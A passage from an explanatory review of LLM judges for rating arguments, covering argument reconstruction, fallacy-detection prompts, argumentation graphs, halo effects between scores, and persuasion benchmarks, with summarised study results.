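| Bicycle letter | Invalid | Valid | The council should not build a cycle lane on a street where hardly anyone cycles. |
| Empty-street letter | Invalid | Valid | If hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, nobody wants a lane. |

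A judge that tests for strict validity gives the bicycle letter and the empty-street letter the same low mark, although the bicycle letter only leaves out a debatable premise. Most letters would get that mark, because people often leave out premises. A judge that tests for charitable validity gives all three letters the same high mark, so their ranking depends entirely on how the judge rates the added premises.

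Forcing every argument into a valid form can also distort it. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tried the *ReviewScore* method on arguments about politics, law and other general topics. All the reconstructions were valid, but the method often turned an argument from observed cases into a strict deduction. The researchers revised the method and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose whether the old or new version's reconstruction was more faithful. Excluding ties, it preferred the old version's 21.4% of the time. A person who checked a sample of such choices agreed with 89.5% of them.

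The revised method rejects added premises that are too broad. One argument in the study holds that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction used a rule about any two practices with that effect. It failed the faithfulness test because the rule would also cover abstinence, which the author clearly did not have in mind. The final version compares only contraception and abortion. This is fairer to the author, but the added premise now does little more than restate the inference, so a judge has to assess much the same step as before.

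The method treats formal fallacies, whose fault lies in their logical form, more strictly than other arguments. A model looks for fallacies before reconstructing an argument, and the reconstruction leaves any formal fallacy in place, so the argument stays invalid. For example, someone might argue that if there were no moral absolutes, cultures would differ widely on issues such as just war. Cultures do differ widely, so there are no moral absolutes. This argument has the same form as the empty-street letter.

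Reconstruction makes all other arguments valid, if necessary by adding a premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. Informal fallacies, whose fault lies in their content, therefore end up in the premises. In one example, GPT-5.2 inserted an appeal to the authority of the scientist Anthony Fauci into an argument against mandatory vaccination. The reconstruction includes the premise that if Fauci says a free society cannot force people into medical procedures, mandatory vaccination should be rejected. A judge can detect the fallacy only by rejecting this premise. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the judge would then reject the whole argument, even though the reconstruction gives other reasons that do not depend on Fauci.

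Treating fallacies separately made the reconstructions more faithful. Again excluding ties, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the reconstructions made this way for 73.6% of arguments containing a formal fallacy and for 56.3% of arguments without any fallacy. But whether an argument is reconstructed strictly or charitably now depends on a model's first reading of the original, including its rhetoric. If the model misses the fallacy in the empty-street letter because of the lively prose, the reconstruction may repair it. The method can revise its decision about fallacies if the reconstruction keeps failing the later tests, but a plausible repair might pass them.

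### Training models on reconstructions

Ryu and colleagues also used their revised method to produce training examples. They collected 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a website of pros and cons, a New York Times column, a dataset on persuasion, and language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstructed each one. The arguments averaged 269 words and eight premises, and about 41% of the premises were unstated.

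The researchers trained two small base models to reconstruct these arguments, then trained them on each of seven tasks. They left out arguments with fallacies because including them had lowered performance on the later tasks. The table compares the results with those of the same models trained only on each task. Scores are accuracy or F1, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, task only | Qwen3-4B, reconstruction first | Qwen3-8B, task only | Qwen3-8B, reconstruction first |
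|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Argument quality (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Argument novelty | 52.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Identifying an unstated premise | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Legal arguments | 47.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

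All 14 scores rose, though some by less than half a point. Part of the gain came simply from training on more argument texts. Training Qwen3-4B on the texts alone raised its logical reasoning score to 78.3, and the reconstructions added only 0.7 points. But on legal arguments, the texts alone raised the model's score to 48.6, and the reconstructions added almost ten points.

Results were less consistent for instruction-tuned models that received no further training on the tasks. Eleven of their 14 scores rose and three fell. The legal score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 65.4 to 61.8.

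These experiments test the effect of training, which may differ from the effect of asking an already trained model to write out premises before each verdict. Higher scores also do not necessarily mean less sensitivity to rhetoric. According to Ryu and colleagues, the WebisCMV20 task requires a model to assess rhetorical as well as logical quality, so a model could improve on it by responding more to rhetoric.

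### Premise-first prompts in tests of fallacy detection

The clearest test of a premise-first prompt gave a poor result. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared seven prompts on seven collections of fallacies, using seven models from Llama 2 13B to GPT-4. The premise-first prompt asked the model to extract the premises and conclusion, decide whether the premises entailed the conclusion, and then name the type of fallacy. Its average rank was 5.84, the worst of the seven. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting averaged 4.33, and a prompt that only listed the possible types averaged 4.90.

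Pan and colleagues think that checking for entailment distracted the models from identifying the type of fallacy. With the premise-first prompt, the models named a type outside the list or found no fallacy in 12.5% of answers. These answers alone do not explain the prompt's poor ranking, because a prompt for a general analysis of the reasoning produced them 15.1% of the time and averaged 4.35.

An entailment check can also wrongly pass a circular argument, such as the study's example "I am a great leader because I make great leadership decisions." The premise more or less entails the conclusion by repeating it. *ReviewScore* needed its separate check for circularity for the same reason.

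Naming a fallacy is a different task from rating an argument. A judge could correctly find that a conclusion does not follow but confuse one type of fallacy with another, which counts as an error in this test but need not affect a rating. The models are also old. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that structure always helps, but it is not strong evidence that premise-first prompts make ratings worse.

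Newer models also gained little from logical structure alone. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) had six models classify 299 short texts by fallacy type. The models averaged 60.2% accuracy with only the fallacy names, 62.1% with a standard logical form for each fallacy, and 68.7% with patterns that combined logical form and typical wording. One such pattern covers questions that presuppose guilt, such as "Have you stopped X?"

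The patterns had an advantage over the standard forms because a model had derived them from other examples in the same collection. Even so, the result suggests that wording can help identify bad reasoning. A reconstruction that turned "Have you stopped wasting public money?" into "The council wastes public money" would keep the accusation but hide that the author had assumed it without argument. A judge could then mistake it for an ordinary premise.

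These tests measured only whether the models chose the right type of fallacy. None presented the same argument in both ornate and plain versions, so they cannot show whether listing the premises first makes the models less sensitive to style.

### Debates as graphs of attacks and supports

In a debate, an argument's strength also depends on how well it withstands replies. Researchers in computational argumentation represent a debate as a graph, with a point for each argument and arrows for attacks and supports. Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD) semantics computes a score for each argument, starting from a weight w. Under the standard formulas, an attacker with score a reduces the weight to w × (1 − a), and a supporter with score s raises it to w + (1 − w) × s. An argument with both gets the average of the two results.

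Suppose every argument starts at 0.5 and one reply attacks the bicycle letter by claiming that a new lane would attract cyclists. Nobody attacks the reply, so it stays at 0.5, and the letter falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Then someone attacks the reply by pointing out that a lane on the next street attracted nobody. The reply falls to 0.25, and the letter rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would rank arguments as QuAD does. The models read 19 online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* as numbered lists of arguments, without the arrows. The table shows the average rank correlation with QuAD for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

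| Prompt | Online debates | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the arguments | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Rank, with three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| List attacks and supports, then rank | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| List, then rank, with three solved examples | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Listing the relations improved the rankings both with and without solved examples, although the lists were often wrong. On the online debates, their F1 against the correct relations was only 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three. Since rankings improved even with the poor lists, some of the benefit may have come from making the models consider the replies at all.

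This study comes closest to measuring an effect of presentation. Sanayei and colleagues divided the online debate arguments into four groups by length. With the simple prompt, the correlations between the model's rankings and QuAD's were 0.42, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.24, from the shortest group to the longest. With listed relations and three examples, they were between 0.63 and 0.69 in every group, so agreement with QuAD varied much less with length. This does not measure style sensitivity, because the groups contained different arguments and nobody padded an argument to see whether its rank changed.

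The order of the arguments still mattered. Shuffling the online debates without changing any attack or support lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation under the fullest prompt from 0.45 to 0.34. On the play, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

Agreement with QuAD also doesn't show that a model judges arguments well. QuAD calculates scores from the graph and the starting weights, not the arguments' wording, and all arguments in this study started with the same weight. Once the graph is fixed, neither rhetoric nor quality can affect the scores, so a silly objection lowers an argument's score as much as a good one does. To rate letters, a judge would still have to assess each argument on its merits, for example by setting the starting weights, and rhetoric could influence that assessment.

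### A second judge that sees only the reconstruction

When one judge does all the steps, the original letter stays in its prompt. The judge might write a neutral list of premises and still rate one as credible because the letter stated it confidently. All 14 judges that Hwang and colleagues tested were susceptible to persuasive wording in solutions, and they often gave inflated scores to wrong ones.

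Using two judges removes the direct influence of the letter. One reads the argument R on the issue Q and writes a reconstruction S. The other receives only the issue, the reconstruction and its own instruction I, and returns the score y:

S = LLM(P(Q, R))

y = LLM(I, Q, S)

Here P is the reconstruction prompt. With a single judge, the score would instead depend on I, Q, R and S together. The two-judge arrangement works much like style neutralization, except that the second judge receives labelled premises and a conclusion rather than a plain letter.

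Rhetoric can still affect the score through the reconstruction. A passionate letter might lead the first judge to overlook a premise, state one too firmly or fill a gap too generously, and the second judge cannot notice any of this. Ryu and colleagues give the example of a newspaper column about salt shakers, whose writer complains that "Big Brother is looming over our meals". The reconstruction rightly leaves this out. But the writer also questions how anyone can accurately determine which deaths salt causes, and the reconstruction turns this doubt into a flat claim that deaths cannot be accurately attributed to salt. A judge that saw only the reconstruction would assess a stronger claim than the one the writer made.

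A separate model could compare the list with the letter and request corrections, as in the faithfulness tests, without giving a score. That model would also read the rhetoric, but it could affect the verdict only by changing the list. People can check the list in the same ways as a neutral rewrite, and a numbered list is easier to compare with the original than continuous prose.

The extra checking adds many model calls. Two judges without any checks need two calls per argument. In *ReviewScore*, a full round of reconstruction, testing and back-translation takes four calls, and an argument needed about three rounds on average, so one criticism can take around a dozen calls before rating begins.

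A researcher could test whether the second judge is worth having by asking a single judge to rate each letter, ornate and plain, once with its own list and once with the list made from the other letter. If the score changes with the letter while the list stays the same, the rhetoric is affecting the score directly, and hiding the letter from the rating judge should help. If the score changes with the list while the letter stays the same, the first judge has written the two lists differently, and a second judge would be affected by the same differences.

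## Scoring persuasiveness and validity separately

A judge that scores persuasiveness separately from validity can record that the ornate letter about Mill Street is compelling, so it may be less likely to count the letter's persuasiveness as good reasoning.

Strict validity is all or nothing, so a validity score out of 10 has to mean something looser, such as how well the premises support the conclusion. Researchers who study argument quality often use the broader terms cogency and effectiveness. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) defines an argument as highly cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it, and defines effectiveness as how persuasively the argument is stated. Cogency comes in degrees, so it can still separate good arguments from bad ones after a charitable reconstruction has made them all valid.

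People also find it hard to keep such qualities apart. The terms "cogency" and "effectiveness" come from a scheme with 15 finer qualities, which the annotators in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* had trouble telling apart. The researchers therefore asked for only four scores: cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness (how well the argument serves the wider debate) and overall quality.

### One call, two calls or two judges

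A judge can return the persuasiveness score p and the validity score v together, in one call:

(p, v) = LLM(I, Q, R)

It can also return them in two calls, each with its own instruction:

p = LLM(Iₚ, Q, R)

v = LLM(Iᵥ, Q, R)

Or two different models can each give one of the scores.

In a single call, the model writes the second score with the first already in its context, so a high score for persuasiveness could raise the score for validity. Two calls prevent this, but the judge in the validity call then has nowhere to record that the letter is compelling, and separate scoring was expected to help because it gave the judge a place to do so. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by having the model score the same letters for validity alone, validity before persuasiveness, and validity after persuasiveness.

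Separate calls also let the judge read a different text for each rating. It needs the original letter to rate persuasiveness, but it can rate validity from a neutral rewrite or a list of premises.

### Leakage from one score to the other

Leakage occurs when an argument's persuasiveness affects its validity score, or vice versa. The table gives scores from two imaginary judges, D and E, who agree about persuasiveness.

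| Invented scores | Persuasiveness, both judges | Validity, judge D | Validity, judge E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle letter, plain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bicycle letter, ornate | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Fire-engine letter, plain | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Fire-engine letter, ornate | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Correlation with persuasiveness | | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Judge D gives each argument the same validity score in both styles. Its persuasiveness and validity scores still correlate at 0.45, because better reasoning also makes a letter more persuasive. Judge E gives ornate letters three extra points for validity, which raises the correlation to 0.95. It also rates the ornate bicycle letter as highly as the plain fire-engine letter.

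The correlation distinguishes the two judges only because each argument appears in both styles. In ordinary collections, people who reason carefully may also write well. If the collection contained only the plain bicycle letter and the ornate fire-engine letter, both judges would give one letter 3 for both persuasiveness and validity, and the other 9 for both. The correlation would be 1 for each judge, so nobody could tell which judge's validity scores were influenced by style.

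Human ratings can show how strongly to expect scores for cogency and effectiveness to correlate. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compares ratings from models and people, using arguments that experts had rated low, medium or high on all 15 qualities. If the two scores correlate much more strongly in a model's ratings than in the experts', leakage is a likely cause.

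A more direct test is to alter one quality and see whether the score for another changes. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 types of alteration, each aimed at a particular aspect of a text, and found that language models confuse the criteria they are supposed to apply. A purely ornamental change to the Mill Street letters should not change their validity score. Adding a fallacy, though, may rightly lower the persuasiveness score as well as the validity score, since some readers will notice it.

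### Carry-over in summaries and essays

Most evidence that one score influences another comes from texts other than arguments. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, and consistency is whether the facts match the article, so a summary can easily have one without the other. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

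The correlation between the experts' coherence and consistency scores may understate how closely the two qualities are related. The experts gave most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with anything. Even so, GPT-4's correlation of 0.979 means that its consistency score added almost no information to its coherence score.

The order of the scores also made some difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rank correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first of the four qualities, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it scored coherence second, third and fourth. The differences are small and both models are old, but asking for validity before persuasiveness takes no extra work.

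Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested whether separate calls reduce carry-over between scores. Twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, rating all five in one call. A good writer tends to do well on every competency, so raw correlations between the scores do not show carry-over. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. The correlation between the remaining errors is called the residual halo, after the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. It averaged 0.264 across the judges.

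Six of the cheaper judges then scored 125 of the essays again, with a separate call for each competency. This cut their median residual halo by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. Some of the halo may remain because the judges still read the whole essay in every call, and an impressive essay can raise each score independently.

This test was exploratory, and a smaller halo does not by itself mean more accurate scores. The judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, too few to reason at length first. But the result suggests that scoring persuasiveness and validity in separate calls is worth trying.

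Human raters have the same problem. Sunkavalli compared judge models with trained people on the same English essays. On one set, the models' median residual halo was 0.19, while the two human raters had values of 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the models' median was 0.37, and the two human raters had values of 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison across different essays had found the opposite, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

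Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rate chemistry answers, essays, chatbot replies and other texts. They ran the judges both with a separate call for each criterion and with the whole rubric in one call. They treat separate calls as the main method, partly to avoid halo effects. Their main conclusions, about whether cheaper classifiers can replace these judges, held in both modes. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost by much less.

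### Using two different models

Choosing a validity judge from another company may not provide much protection against rhetoric that sways the persuasiveness judge, because very different models can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was most confident and wrong according to human labels, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. These errors were not specifically about rhetoric, and some may come from a shared idea of how strictly to mark.

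Scores from two models are also hard to compare because some models grade much more harshly than others. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, which have a maximum score of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it. If they differed by as much on the Mill Street letters, with Llama scoring persuasiveness and Claude scoring validity, the average letter would appear about two points out of ten more persuasive than valid, even if people rated the two qualities equally. Both models need to score a set of letters with known human ratings before the gap between their scores can be interpreted.

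### Persuasive debaters and winning debaters

Robinson and colleagues studied debates with separate rankings for persuasiveness and formal result, and found that the two measures can diverge widely. Their platform, PERSUASIO, produced 192 debates among 22 participants: 144 between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students.

Under the rules, a speaker can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, ask a question, concede a point or retract one. The platform tracks the claims each speaker is committed to. A speaker wins when the opponent accepts the speaker's opening claim or withdraws their own. A debate is a draw if no one has won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a student is taking part.

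Robinson and colleagues turned both the debate results and the crowdworkers' judgements into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant a strength θ such that

probability that i beats j = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Two participants of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. If one participant's strength is higher by 1, its chance of winning is e/(e + 1), or about 73%. A drawn debate counted as half a win for each side. The table shows some of the participants' ranks.

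| Participant | Place by persuasiveness | Place by formal result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, several agents with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, several agents with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |
| Student 3 | 19 | 22 |

In the multi-agent versions, separate model calls proposed sentences and chose the most persuasive, and retrieval supplied examples from a database of political statements. The models held the top nine places for persuasiveness, but students took five of the top ten in the formal ranking. (The paper's text gives six, but its table lists five.) Adding agents and retrieval moved GPT-4o from third to first for persuasiveness but from fourth to 13th in the formal ranking.

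The two rankings partly agree. They put about 38% of all pairs of participants in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. Unrelated rankings of 22 participants would agree at least this well about 6% of the time. Chance may also explain some of the large changes in rank, since the 13 students appeared in only about five debates each.

### Whether rhetoric can win the formal debate

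The rules behind the formal ranking do not check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, although Robinson and colleagues call the ranking "logical". When a speaker gives reasons for a claim, the platform adds them to the speaker's commitments without testing whether they support the claim. A speaker who repeated the empty-street fallacy in every turn could lose only by conceding or retracting.

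Rhetoric can also affect the result. A model loses when it concedes its opponent's opening claim or withdraws its own, and further model calls check its replies for either. The model writes each reply with the opponent's words in its prompt, so stirring language could win a concession that the argument did not deserve. No independent judge decides the outcome, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral adjudicator might produce different results.

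GPT-4o classified the moves in debates with a student. On a test set of 60 sentences, the candidate models scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on an accuracy measure averaged over the six kinds of move. They often confused asking why with asking a neutral question. Neither move ends a debate, so the error rate for concessions was probably lower.

The formal ranking therefore measures how well a participant holds a position under the rules, which is related to good reasoning but isn't the same as validity. The two rankings also had different judges, and the crowdworkers read four-turn excerpts while the formal results came from whole debates. The rankings diverge, but the study doesn't show that one judge can separate persuasiveness from validity when given a single text.

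### Conflicting measures of persuasiveness

Researchers can check a persuasiveness score against an audience's reactions, but audience members disagree. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala et al., 2024) used 833 political debates from a website where users had voted on which side was more convincing. GPT-4 matched the majority in 60.5% of debates, and individual voters agreed with the majority 60.7% of the time. With three possible answers (for, against or tie), random guessing would match 33.3%. GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a single voter, who is not a very reliable guide to what the others find convincing.

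Automated measures of persuasiveness disagree even more. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. In one test, a judge compares short written arguments. Another measures how far a simulated listener changes its stance, and a third counts the dollars a simulated listener gives to a con artist.

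Seven models came first in at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. Across the eight tests with stable results, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.25. Repeated runs were consistent enough that noise probably does not explain the disagreement between tests.

Refusals partly explain the weak correlation between tests. Several tests require the model to deceive or manipulate, and a model that refuses scores zero however persuasive it might have been. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. The kind of persuasion also seems to matter. The five tests of honest persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three tests of manipulation averaged 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the honest ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this pattern as only indicative because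 there were just eight tests.

These tests rank persuading models, not judges, so they don't measure how much judges would disagree about a particular letter, but they do show that "persuasive" is too vague an instruction. A judge could rate how well the Mill Street letter reads, or how likely it is to turn an undecided resident against the lane, and the two ratings might differ considerably. The instruction should therefore name an audience and an outcome.

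If the persuasiveness score is used only to protect the validity score, its accuracy matters less than its effect on the validity score. Asking for it should make the validity score less sensitive to style without making it worse at distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

### When the judge also gives an overall verdict

Many prompts call for an overall verdict as well as separate scores. In a sample prompt from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), the judge scores two answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, then names a winner in a separate field. As with Soumik's five-criterion rubric, the winner doesn't have to be the answer with the better scores. A judge could give the ornate bicycle letter 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for validity, give the plain fire-engine letter 5 and 9, and still choose the bicycle letter.

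In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined which of a judge's separate scores its overall verdict tends to follow. They had judges compare chatbots' answers with a reference model's and give a preference overall and on each of five criteria. The table shows how closely each criterion tracked the overall result, averaged over four judges that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

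| Criterion | Correlation with the overall result |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations use each chatbot's average scores over many answers, so they would probably be lower for single answers. They also do not show that style determined the verdict, because the judge could have picked a winner first and then adjusted its style score to match.

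A second test gives better evidence of cause because Feuer and colleagues altered one chatbot's answers and measured how much its overall score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the answers sarcastically, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 96%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, even though conciseness was one of the criteria.

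The two changes are not equally large, because sarcasm affects a whole answer, while a wrong fact affects only part of it. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may also have missed some of the wrong facts. Still, scoring correctness separately did not make factual errors count for much in the verdict.

The simplest solution is to leave out the overall verdict and calculate the result from the scores. To find the better reasoning, a program can choose the letter with the higher validity score and ignore persuasiveness. Averaging the two scores would let rhetoric affect the result. If the ornate bicycle letter got 10 for persuasiveness and 3 for validity, and the plain fire-engine letter got 3 and 9, the bicycle letter would win by 6.5 to 6.

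A fixed rule cannot correct leakage already in the validity scores. Judge E gave both the ornate bicycle letter and the plain fire-engine letter 6 for validity, so a program comparing those scores would report a tie.
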